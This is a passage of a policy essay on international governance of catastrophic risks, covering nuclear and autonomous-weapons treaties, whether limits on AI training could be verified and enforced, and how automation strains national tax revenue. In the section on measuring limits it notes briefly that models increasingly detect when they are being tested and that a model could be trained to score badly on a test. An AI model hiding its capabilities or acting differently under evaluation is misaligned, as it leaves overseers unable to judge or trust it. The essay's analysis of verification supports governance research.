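The protocol was also unusually good value. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated at the time that the benefits to Americans, mostly from preventing skin cancer, would be more than a hundred times the cost. The benefits to the United States would have far exceeded the cost even if it had acted alone. Companies also had, or could develop, substitutes for most of the chemicals, while governments have no harmless substitute for a nuclear deterrent.

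### Nuclear arms control after New START

The United States and Russia have limited their nuclear weapons through separate treaties. The world's stock of warheads fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 now. The treaties and the end of the Cold War both contributed to this. In 1991 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev each withdrew thousands of short-range weapons without a treaty.

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Each country could inspect the other's forces up to 18 times a year, and they regularly exchanged information about their missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

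The expiry of New START left the United States and Russia, which have the two largest nuclear arsenals, without an agreed legal limit for the first time in decades. Either country could add warheads to its existing missiles much faster than it could build new missiles. Satellites can count missile silos but can't easily tell how many warheads are inside a missile, so each side may have to plan for the other's missiles being fully loaded. Any replacement treaty would also have to deal with China, which has refused to join such talks while its arsenal is much smaller.

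These treaties suggest that bitter rivals can agree to detailed inspections when both want them, but the inspections ended when relations broke down, which is when they would have been most useful.

### The dangers that law leaves out

Rhodes and Kemp mapped the rules on each catastrophic danger. They found that international law covers nuclear weapons and climate change, but usually without adequate means of enforcement. It largely does not cover catastrophic uses of AI or attempts to cool the planet artificially. No central body coordinates the response to all these dangers or looks for new ones.

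The amount of law on a danger is a poor guide to how well governments manage it. Few formal rules cover asteroids, yet national space agencies share their observations openly, and the warning system works fairly well. Preparations for an impact are much weaker. A long manual explains how existing law applies to cyberwarfare, but it isn't binding and only NATO members had endorsed it.

The map is several years old. Governments have since issued the declarations and set up the panels on AI, but the most recent attempt to start negotiating binding rules on a dangerous use of AI failed in November 2026.

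### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a person approving each attack. States have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members. Members restrict particular weapons by adding protocols to the treaty, and a 1995 protocol banned lasers designed to blind people before armies began using them. Members have agreed to few new restrictions since then.

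On 22 October 2026, 50 states, including Brazil, France and Germany, called for a strict mandate to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons. Under their plan, experts would meet for 25 days in 2027 and report a draft that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, none of them a great power, proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability.

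More than 100 states wanted a new law, according to Guardian reporting cited in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98, including states that were only "open to" negotiating a binding agreement, according to the legal news service Jurist. If all 98 belong to the convention, they make up about three-quarters of its members.

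The United States preferred voluntary standards for autonomous weapons, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already covered them. Supporters of new rules replied that governments didn't have machines that choose targets in mind when they wrote those laws. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, so any member could block a mandate to negotiate new rules.

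The conference opened on 16 November with a dispute over the rights of observers, which Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed how the text changed during the week. He writes for a newsletter from Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. The proposal went through these stages:

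1. Early in the week, a clear majority supported a plan to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states supported a one-year deadline.
2. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all the important parts in square brackets, which mark text that they haven't agreed. One suggested replacement for "negotiate" was "consider and formulate".
3. During Friday night, supporters gave up the demand for a protocol and offered to negotiate "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".
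4. At about two in the morning, a weaker draft left open whether the result would be binding. Russia still reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions".
5. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

The conference adopted this version on 21 November. An expert group will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it binding. Since the group must also work by consensus, Russia or the United States could block it again.

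The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, welcomed the mandate as "a significant step forward" (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called it a significant achievement but acknowledged that people could see it less favourably. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules immediately. The mandate at least requires the experts to produce a draft, but the supporters of a treaty made nearly all the concessions.

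They could now negotiate outside the convention to avoid its consensus rule, as Løvold recommends. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did this in the 1990s, and more than 160 states joined the resulting treaty. Members have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. But China, Russia and the United States never joined, and Russia has used landmines widely in Ukraine. Five European countries near Russia then withdrew so that they could use mines to defend themselves. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers could discourage other countries from using them, but it might be similarly fragile.

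### What the successes have in common

The biological and chemical weapons conventions offer the closest thing to a fair comparison of treaties with and without inspection. Both ban a whole class of weapons and have almost the same members, but only the chemical convention has inspectors. Under it, governments verifiably destroyed enormous stockpiles, and investigators publicly identified Syria as a violator. Under the biological convention, the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme for nearly two decades. Inspection probably helped, although it didn't stop Syria from cheating.

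Even this comparison is imperfect. Negotiators finished the chemical convention after the Cold War, when the United States and Russia already wanted to get rid of weapons that were expensive to store and of limited use against well-equipped armies. Biological weapons are also harder to inspect for, so the same number of inspectors might have achieved less.

The Montreal Protocol had almost every advantage: violations that outsiders could detect, penalties for staying out, money for poorer members, affordable substitutes, and limits that a majority could tighten. We can't tell from one success which of these was essential. The four treaties are also famous cases, not a random sample, and Hoffman and colleagues' larger sample has its own selection problem.

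The great powers' own interests may explain much of this pattern. They agreed to strong rules on CFCs and chemical weapons, which they could do without, but kept their nuclear weapons. In Geneva, two of them refused to restrict a weapon they still hoped to use. Copying the Montreal Protocol's penalties into a treaty on such weapons would not by itself make them sign it.

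## Whether limits on AI could be verified, enforced and agreed in time

A limit on AI development would require more of the great powers than the binding rules on autonomous weapons that two of them blocked in Geneva, and each power would also need to know that its rivals were complying. AI is the hardest case for anyone who thinks international limits are feasible, because it is valuable and easy to copy, and much of the work on it leaves hardly any physical trace.

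### When cheating pays

Suppose that a government would gain *G* by cheating successfully instead of complying. If the others caught it, it would be worse off by *L* than if it had got away with it. If the chance of detection is *p*, the government does better to comply when

*G* < *pL*

If cheating brings a gain of 10 and getting caught brings a loss of 30, the chance of detection has to exceed one in three to deter it. Inspectors can therefore miss many violations and still deter cheating. If three independent methods each had a 15 per cent chance of exposing a secret project, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.85³, or about 39 per cent.

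Detection deters cheating only if other countries punish the violations they find. If they punished only half of them, the chance of detection would have to exceed two in three to deter cheating. A government that expected to gain 40 by cheating would do so even if it were certain to be caught. People who think the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the world believe the gain is at least that large.

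### Treaties that enforce themselves

No court can make a great power obey a treaty, so the treaty's members have to enforce it themselves. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Scott Barrett argued that a treaty lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving or cheating once the others respond.

A simple model explains why treaties with many members often promise little. Suppose that each of 190 identical countries can cut pollution at a cost of 10 to itself, and that every country benefits from each cut:

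| Benefit to every country from one country's cut | Size of the group that holds together | What each country would gain if all 190 cut |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 560 |
| 0.06 | 167 | 1.4 |

In the first row, four countries that cut together each receive benefits of 12 at a cost of 10. If one left, the remaining three would receive only 9 each, so they would stop cutting too and the country that left would lose its benefits. A fifth member could leave knowing that the other four would carry on. The treaty therefore stays at four members, although everyone would gain enormously if all 190 countries joined. Nearly all countries stay in the treaty only when there is little to gain from cooperating.

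Governments can escape this trap by changing the payoffs, as they did when they restricted trade with countries outside the Montreal Protocol. A pause in AI development has a different advantage because it could begin with just two countries, the United States and China. If either resumed work, the other would too, and both would be back in the race they had wanted to avoid. Neither would need an outside body to punish the other, but each would have to discover a violation in time.

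### Chips and where they are

Inspectors would start with chips. Ansari rates 20 ways of checking or controlling AI hardware by how ready they are. Ansari reports that fewer than two dozen plants could make advanced chips in 2023, so a register tracking new chips from manufacture to disposal is feasible in the near term.

A trusted server could also check roughly where a chip is by sending it a coded challenge and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two thousandths of a second proves that the chip is less than 300 kilometres away. A network of several dozen servers might cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years, and Nvidia's H100 chips already contain secure hardware that could answer the challenge.

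An owner could unplug a chip to stop it answering a location check, so Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, wants future chips to work only if they can prove their location. This would not affect chips already sold. Nobody has a full list of them, smuggled chips leave no formal records, and armed forces may refuse to declare theirs. Most of the world's AI computing power is in fairly few large data centres, so inspectors could find most of it, but the remainder might still be enough for a dangerous training run.

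### Data centres and their power use

Inspectors could visit data centres without any new technology. They could find undeclared ones by looking for heavy electricity use or for waste heat in infrared images, but only if the sites are large. Sixteen H100s, the most that the MIRI draft treaty would leave unmonitored, draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car.

Electricity use also can't show what the chips are doing. On a power meter, a climate simulation may look much like AI training, and Ansari found no published study of how often such readings would cause false alarms.

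If countries trusted no other method, they could switch off their AI chips and let inspectors from a rival state confirm that the chips had no power. Barnett calls this a last resort because it would also stop people from using existing AI on those chips. Still, countries can already verify a halt at the sites they know about if they accept that loss. Most research on verification is about ways to avoid it.

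### Training runs

A treaty that limited AI training but let people keep using AI would need a way to distinguish training from use. Software can already identify training from power use, network traffic and similar signals. It was 95 per cent accurate in tests on ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to hide their training.

Even that accuracy would cause many false alarms if training were rare. If 1,000 of 100,000 computing jobs were training runs, and the software classified 95 per cent of each group correctly, it would flag 950 training runs and 4,950 other jobs. Inspectors would therefore need a second test for everything it flagged.

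Developers could also hide a large training run by splitting it up. The language model BLOOM took about 5.8 × 10²³ operations to train, which a developer could in theory disguise as 58 separate runs of 10²² each, the level below which the MIRI draft would leave developers alone. Start-ups have already trained fairly small models using computers on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. In one case the computers exchanged results only once every 38 minutes, which makes such a project harder to detect from its network traffic.

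The better solution would be a chip that reliably recorded how much training it had done. An H100 already counts its own operations, but engineers designed the counters to find faults, not to resist tampering by a dishonest owner. Its secure hardware can verify work on one chip but not yet a run on thousands. Developers could also save snapshots of a model during training, so that inspectors could rerun parts of the training and check that the results matched. Several research groups, including Ben Harack and colleagues in 2025, have worked on such methods, but none is ready for use in a treaty.

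Ansari cites an estimate that chips with secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If manufacturers began work in January 2027, inspectors could start relying on the chips between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

These chips would not have to be tamper-proof. A government with a good laboratory could probably defeat the protection on one chip, but doing this to thousands would be extremely expensive. Ansari therefore recommends designs in which tampering leaves marks. If a government had altered 5 per cent of its chips, inspectors who examined 60 at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one altered chip. A flaw secretly built into every chip at the factory would be more dangerous, because no chip would look different from the others.

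### Research

AI research is the hardest activity to check because it needs so little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the improvements in method behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

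Inspectors would therefore depend mostly on people. Of the 28 measures Scher lists, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work seem the most useful for finding secret projects, and both are available now. One model is the US financial regulator's reward scheme, which gives people who report fraud 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

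Inspectors could work permanently on site at companies that disclose their AI work, as they do at every American nuclear power plant. AI systems could read the companies' code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. But someone would have to check that each company had submitted all of its code and that nobody had tricked the reviewing system.

Researchers working in secret would also have trouble using what they found. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so they have to be tested on many chips. If inspectors reviewed the code for every large training run, they could look for methods that nobody had published before the treaty. To avoid these inspections, a government would have to hide a large data centre as well as a laboratory.

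Verifying AI research depends largely on human researchers, who can have second thoughts and talk to a journalist. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, a secret project will need only chips, electricity and a few loyal staff, which is why Scher considers undeclared data centres the most difficult problem. Research is therefore probably easier to verify now than it will be in the future.

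### Why a pause gets harder to police

A pause could become less stable even while both sides were keeping it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower learns from the leader as well as doing its own research. It has less to copy as it gets closer, so it would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped.

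During the pause neither country's AI improves, but both keep adding chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that began to cheat later would have more computing power and would catch up sooner:

| Months into the pause | Months a secret project needs to catch up | Value of the agreement to each country, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 |
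| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

In this example, an open race is worth 1.0 to each country, so the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months.

The last column comes from the compliance condition. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 before the cost of monitoring, and successful cheating is worth 3.2. If the other country discovers the cheating in time, it resumes its own work, and both get the 1.0 of an open race. A country therefore gains 0.7 by cheating successfully, but being caught lowers its payoff by 2.2, from 3.2 to 1.0. To deter cheating, inspectors need a 32 per cent chance (0.7 divided by 2.2) of catching a cheat before it catches up. The less time they have, the harder they must search to keep that chance, and the cost of monitoring eventually exceeds what the countries gain from the pause.

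The date depends heavily on the assumptions. The agreement would last at least 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, but no agreement would be possible if it cost twice as much. If the leader took two months to restart its programme, the agreement would last only 10.9 months. It would last 25.5 months if both countries also promised to do the same safety research and could verify this. A follower that was six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader would catch up in only 4.4 months, and the agreement could not start unless monitoring became cheaper.

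All of these figures are well short of the five-year pause in Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project that would begin in 2035. But Gan chose the inputs for illustration, so the dates aren't forecasts. In the model, the cheating country can also use its full research programme. If inspectors were watching most of that country's chips, a secret project could use only the hidden ones and would probably catch up much more slowly. If the treaty also stopped the growth in computing power, the time available would stop shrinking. The model is best read as a reason to control the stock of chips as well as their use.

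In the example, a 32 per cent chance of detection is enough to make cheating not worth the risk, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Reducing that to 5 per cent would take about eight times as much monitoring, which neither country would pay for. This is worrying if a single success could be fatal, or if a leader is reckless or misjudges the odds.

The threat to resume the race also has to be believable. In the example above, racing carries a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe. When Gan raises this to 80 per cent, the leader would prefer to keep waiting even after discovering that its rival cheated, so the threat fails. The agreement then works only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after safety research has made a race less deadly. The countries most afraid of AI would want a pause the most, but they would need some other penalty to deter cheating, such as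 trade sanctions or sabotage of the rival's project.

### Changes that nobody can undo

Gan asks how long an agreement could last once it had started. Barnett is concerned that governments will wait until they can no longer start one. *The Closing Window* lists 15 ways in which they could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how easily they could recover from each:

- **Almost impossible to reverse (5):** improvements in training methods, a new approach that needs far less computing power, and the development, public release or independent spread of a catastrophically dangerous model.
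- **Difficult to reverse (6):** the spread of untracked chips and of chip factories, training across many small sites, failed limits on research, a society that depends on AI, and a world with more competing powers.
- **Reversible (4):** ways to fool chip monitors, lobbying by AI companies, governments' refusal to accept inspection, and their unwillingness to punish violations.

Most of the political obstacles to an agreement today could disappear after an election or a scare, but irreversible technical changes keep accumulating. A government that waits for the politics to improve may find a willing partner only after these changes have made a treaty unworkable.

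A limit on training has to come before anyone builds a dangerous model, because even a government that deleted every copy afterward could not prove it had done so. Training the model might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few would be enough to run it. Its weights might take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and developers routinely make many copies during training.

Barnett gives no dates and admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are. Barnett and Scher work at MIRI, which wants a halt and so has a reason to stress urgency. But proving that a file no longer exists is difficult whatever one believes about extinction. Several measures Barnett recommends, such as tracking chips and researching ways to monitor them, would be fairly cheap and would not commit any government to a halt.

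### What should a limit measure?

Most proposals would limit the computing power used in training, because chips and power stations are hard to hide. But developers keep learning to train more capable models with less computing power. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capability. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Belfield's plan would have used that figure as the threshold for official scrutiny, so it would have missed these models.

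A lower limit would only postpone the problem. Estimates cited by Barnett suggest that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to 10²² after about four years at the slow rate, or about 13 months at the fast one, to keep the permitted level of ability constant. Sixteen H100s at full speed can perform 10²² operations in a week. A ban on research into better methods would slow the decline, but inspectors would find that ban the hardest to check.

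Limits on training also miss other ways to improve a model. A developer can let it work for longer on each question, or can train a large model, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller one that stays under the limit. Compute is still a useful measure. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A cap on it would make progress slower and more expensive, but would not set a maximum level of ability.

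Another option is to measure the model itself. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The limits would rise over time, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on this among themselves, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

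A week earlier OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a shared measure called perplexity, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If the model gave probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually came next, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

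For example, a model that gave probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125 to two words would have a perplexity of 4, the same as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity for models.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It has an advantage over compute, because a better training method that improved prediction would show up in the score. But Kaplan argues that it misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. That training can make a model much better at writing software or planning an attack without making it better at predicting text. A company could also train its model to do badly on the test text. Anthropic competes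 with OpenAI, but it published its own perplexity figures and offered to work on the problem, so this isn't simply an attempt to defeat a rival's idea.

According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026), OpenAI's limits could rest only partly on perplexity. Other tests of ability would help, though Scher warns that models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Inspectors also can't test a model they don't know about. A treaty would probably have to rely on compute to find large projects and on tests of ability to decide which may continue.

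In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismisses OpenAI's proposal as a way of saying "there are no limits". This criticism is fair if companies judge their own safeguards and raise the limits when they like, but the same rule could stop a company for years if an independent body made those decisions.

### Waiting for a crisis

Better measurement won't help if the great powers don't want a limit. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) for the British research institute Chatham House, argues that the present deadlock makes binding limits nearly impossible. The United States can regulate its own companies and sees no reason to let others do it. China cannot accept inspections that would expose its companies' models and training methods. Better summits won't change either position, but a crisis might, because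 governments would have to act quickly and would find it harder to defend doing nothing.

Supporters of global limits on AI point to the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986. Within five months, governments adopted a convention that required them to notify each other of such accidents. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments created a board to watch for dangers to the world's financial system and agreed to make banks hold more capital.

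These examples are weaker than they look. The Chernobyl convention made governments report accidents but didn't restrict anyone's reactors. The new banking rules gave banks until 2019 to comply fully. Picking out crises that led to rules also leaves out those that led to nothing binding, such as the nuclear scare of 1946 and the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Supporters can say that the break-in was too small, but if they can say that about any crisis that didn't lead to rules, it's hard to see what would count against their argument.

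Governments have also sometimes agreed to limit weapons without a crisis. They banned the use of blinding lasers, and in 1967 they agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, although nobody had done so. It probably helped that neither weapon was essential to anyone's plans, which is much less true of AI.

Wilkinson and colleagues don't want a crisis, and they warn that if governments simply wait for one before writing rules, the resulting system may be "badly designed and prone to failure". Frightened officials might ban the kind of AI that caused the last accident and ignore a more dangerous kind. They might also blame a foreign rival and race harder to develop AI.

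With AI, unlike banking, the crisis could be the release of a dangerous model, and rules made afterwards would come too late to recall it. Replacing the world's chips would also take years, even with strong political will.

The best part of the Chatham House argument is therefore its advice on how to prepare for a crisis. Chatham House argues that crises mostly lead governments to use plans and institutions that already exist. The paper recommends draft treaties that governments could adopt quickly, agreed lines that no AI system may cross, emergency powers for national AI institutes and private channels between rival governments. The AI channel that the United States and China have promised would be a start on those private channels. These preparations would also be useful if something other than a disaster created the political will to act.

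### A test that could settle part of the argument

Rival countries could test how well inspection works before agreeing to any limits. Each could offer a few data centres for a joint exercise. Inspectors would count the chips and monitor their use, while a separate team tried to run forbidden training, divide it between sites or hide a cluster somewhere in the country.

Both sides should set the exercise's standard for success in advance. If cheating would bring a gain of 10 and getting caught would bring a loss of 30, inspectors would have to find more than a third of the hidden projects to deter it. Suppose they found 8 out of 12. If their true success rate were only one in three, they would find at least 8 less than 2 per cent of the time, so the result would be good evidence that they had met the standard. They would also have to find the projects within a few months, raise few false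 alarms and learn nothing valuable about the host's models.

Governments could also learn from a failed exercise. If the inspectors found large training runs but missed small experiments, governments could agree to limit training without claiming to control research. The exercise would provide less evidence about a state's most secret military sites, which no government would offer for practice. It also could not show that the countries wanted a limit or would punish a violation.

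The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar with nuclear tests. In 1974 they signed a treaty limiting the size of underground tests, but the United States didn't ratify it, largely because the two sides disagreed about how to measure the explosions. In 1988 each let the other's scientists bring instruments to its test site and measure a nuclear blast. In 1990 they agreed on new verification rules, and the treaty took effect, sixteen years after they had signed it.

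## Whether automation needs international rules

A treaty that banned the most dangerous AI would still let companies use other AI to replace their staff. Vision of Earth lists automation among the problems for global governance, but describes it as a growing strain on societies rather than a threat to the species. A government doesn't need access to foreign data centres to help people who have lost their jobs, so it isn't obvious that automation belongs on the same list as war and engineered pathogens.

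### What governments can do alone

National governments already control most of the policies that determine how automation affects people, including taxes, schools, unemployment benefits and labour law. Denmark, for example, lets employers dismiss workers fairly easily but pays generous benefits and funds retraining. If a neighbouring country treats its displaced workers badly, Danish workers lose little, whereas one negligent country can endanger all the others in a pandemic.

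Governments also don't know how large the problem will be. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) describes two opposing effects. AI can replace workers whose tasks it can do, but it can also make workers more productive, which may lead employers to hire more of them. The Treasury concludes that existing studies can't determine the overall effect, and that public authorities must help workers change jobs. Countries can learn from each other's attempts, but a worldwide rule on retraining or redundancy pay would probably suit some of them badly.

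This argument about how to protect workers is convincing, but it leaves open who would pay. A government needs tax revenue to support people who lose from automation, and those who gain may be in another country, where it may be unable to tax them.

### When the gains go abroad

Suppose an insurance company in a middle-income country pays its clerks a total of $1 million a year, and the government collects 15 per cent of that, or $150,000, in income tax. The insurer then replaces all the clerks with an AI service from a foreign company. Under most tax treaties, a country can tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has an office or other fixed presence there, so assume the government gets nothing from the AI company. It can still tax the insurer's extra profit, at 25 per cent:

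| Yearly fee for the AI service | Insurer's extra profit | Tax on the extra profit | Change in the government's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $900,000 | $225,000 | +$75,000 |
| $400,000 | $600,000 | $150,000 | None |
| $700,000 | $300,000 | $75,000 | −$75,000 |

The result depends on the price of AI. If AI companies compete hard and charge little, most of the gain stays in the country, and the government can afford to help the clerks. If one or two companies dominate the market and charge a lot, most of the gain leaves. The example leaves out sales taxes. It also leaves out the cost of supporting the clerks, which could turn the result in the first row into a loss.

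A country whose workers serve foreign clients is in a worse position. If an American bank replaces a call centre in Manila with AI, the saving goes to the bank's owners or customers. The Philippines loses the wages, and no local company becomes more profitable. The Philippine government cannot tax the bank's saving, however good its own policies are. This is the best reason to treat automation as partly an international problem.

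### What has happened to jobs so far

The most detailed evidence comes from the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from a fixed set of firms with between 3.5 and 5 million employees in total. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could do. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers had no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent.

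The gap came from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. It was largest in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use AI to help with their own work.

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap between the most and least exposed jobs, and Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that the slowdown in hiring began before ChatGPT. The gap also halves, from about 18 percentage points to 9, after allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation. For 2022 to 2024, it was only about 2 points in a national survey, compared with 13 in the payroll data. But the exposed jobs had already lost their pandemic gains by November 2022, and the gap kept widening for more than three years after that. AI is a plausible cause of the gap, but how much it contributed is uncertain.

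Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, found a similar pattern in France using official records of hiring from January 2019 to March 2026. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28 per cent in the most exposed occupations after November 2022, and by 7.5 per cent in the least exposed. Employers now hire about 75,000 fewer young people a year on permanent contracts in the exposed occupations. Young workers in those occupations also left their jobs less often, leaving fewer vacancies to fill, so the fall in hiring does not mean that 75,000 jobs disappear each year. Total employment at firms that used AI heavily did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

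The Canadian evidence is weaker still. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a Statistics Canada study, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not AI could do much of the work. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reports on a newer study by the agency that found youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

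Each of these studies covers one rich country, so none can show whether AI moves income from one country to another. In the American study, young people also lost ground in exposed jobs that are hard to do remotely, such as bank teller and receptionist, so outsourcing to other countries is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

If AI moves income between countries, call centres are a likely place for it to start, because many serve customers abroad. In the Philippines, call centres and similar firms employ well over a million people. These firms might lose little work at first if foreign clients automated simple calls at home but kept sending harder ones to Manila.

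So far, the evidence that young people in rich countries are finding fewer openings is stronger than the evidence that AI is destroying jobs across borders. A government that depends on this industry would still be unwise to wait for proof, because if jobs disappeared, its tax revenue would fall just as more people needed help.

### How tax competition works

Even a country with plenty of automated industry may struggle to tax it. Suppose that A and B each have 100 in profits from automated production and tax them at 20 per cent. A then cuts its rate to 10 per cent, and companies move 60 of their profits there from B:

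| Situation | Profits in A | Profits in B | A's revenue | B's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both tax at 20% | 100 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| A cuts its rate to 10% | 160 | 40 | 16 | 8 |
| B also cuts to 10%, and the companies return | 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 |

If A halves its rate, it has to attract every company in B just to break even, so a smaller cut is more tempting. If A cut its rate to 15 per cent and attracted 40 of B's profits, it would collect 21, up from 20, and B would collect 12. B would then have good reason to match the cut, leaving both with 15, and each could be tempted to cut again. The two countries could reach 10 per cent through a series of cuts that each looked sensible at the time.

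A small country can gain from a tax cut much more easily. If it has 10 in profits at home, it collects 2 at a rate of 20 per cent. Halving the rate raises its revenue if it attracts more than 10 from abroad, a tenth of what B has. This helps to explain why so many tax havens are small.

Companies can also move profits abroad without moving any machines. A company can transfer the rights to its software to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, which then charges the rest of the group to use it. AI companies are well placed to do this because much of their value is in software. Data centres are harder to move because they need land and a lot of electricity, and companies also stay where they can find skilled staff. Some economists welcome tax competition as a check on wasteful governments, but it is a serious problem for a government that needs to replace the income tax it lost when clerks' jobs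 were automated.

### The minimum tax and the American exemption

In 2021 more than 130 countries and territories agreed on a 15 per cent minimum tax for large multinational companies. They negotiated it through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. If a company pays less than 15 per cent on its profits in one country, governments can collect the difference in three ways:

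- **Domestic top-up tax:** the country where the company reports the profits collects it.
- **Income Inclusion Rule:** the country where the company has its headquarters collects it.
- **Undertaxed Profits Rule:** other countries where the company operates collect it if nobody else has.

In the example above, if A taxed the 60 in profits at 10 per cent, B could collect another 5 per cent, or 3, from companies headquartered in B. Moving to A would then save those companies 5 percentage points instead of 10. A would do better to charge 15 per cent and collect the 3 itself. Countries can still compete down to 15 per cent, but the minimum tax removes most of the reward for going lower.

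The United States objected to other governments topping up its companies' taxes. In June 2025 the G7 agreed to exempt American multinationals from the Income Inclusion Rule and the Undertaxed Profits Rule, on the grounds that US law already taxed them enough, according to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026). The OECD announced on 5 January 2026 that 147 countries and territories had accepted the exemption. It applies to financial years starting in 2026 or later, and at that point only the United States qualified, according to the accounting firm RSM. The United States taxes its companies' foreign profits, but it lets them combine results across countries, so high taxes in one can offset very low taxes in another.

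Milin and Georges, in *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, argue that the deal is flawed but better than the collapse of the system. Weil's *OECD Inclusive Framework Reaches Agreement on Pillar Two Side-by-Side Package* explains that the exemption leaves domestic top-up taxes in place, so any country can still collect 15 per cent on the profits that an American company reports there. But most of the leading AI companies outside China are American, and if they report their profits in a country that chooses to tax them lightly, no other government can now use the minimum tax to collect the difference.

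### The talks at the United Nations

The minimum tax also brings no revenue to a country where an AI company has customers but reports no profits, such as the insurer's country in the earlier example. Several governments have tried taxing digital companies' local sales instead. Canada planned such a tax, but in June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks because of it, and Canada withdrew it within days. Even a tax on sales inside one country may therefore depend on whether a more powerful country will tolerate it.

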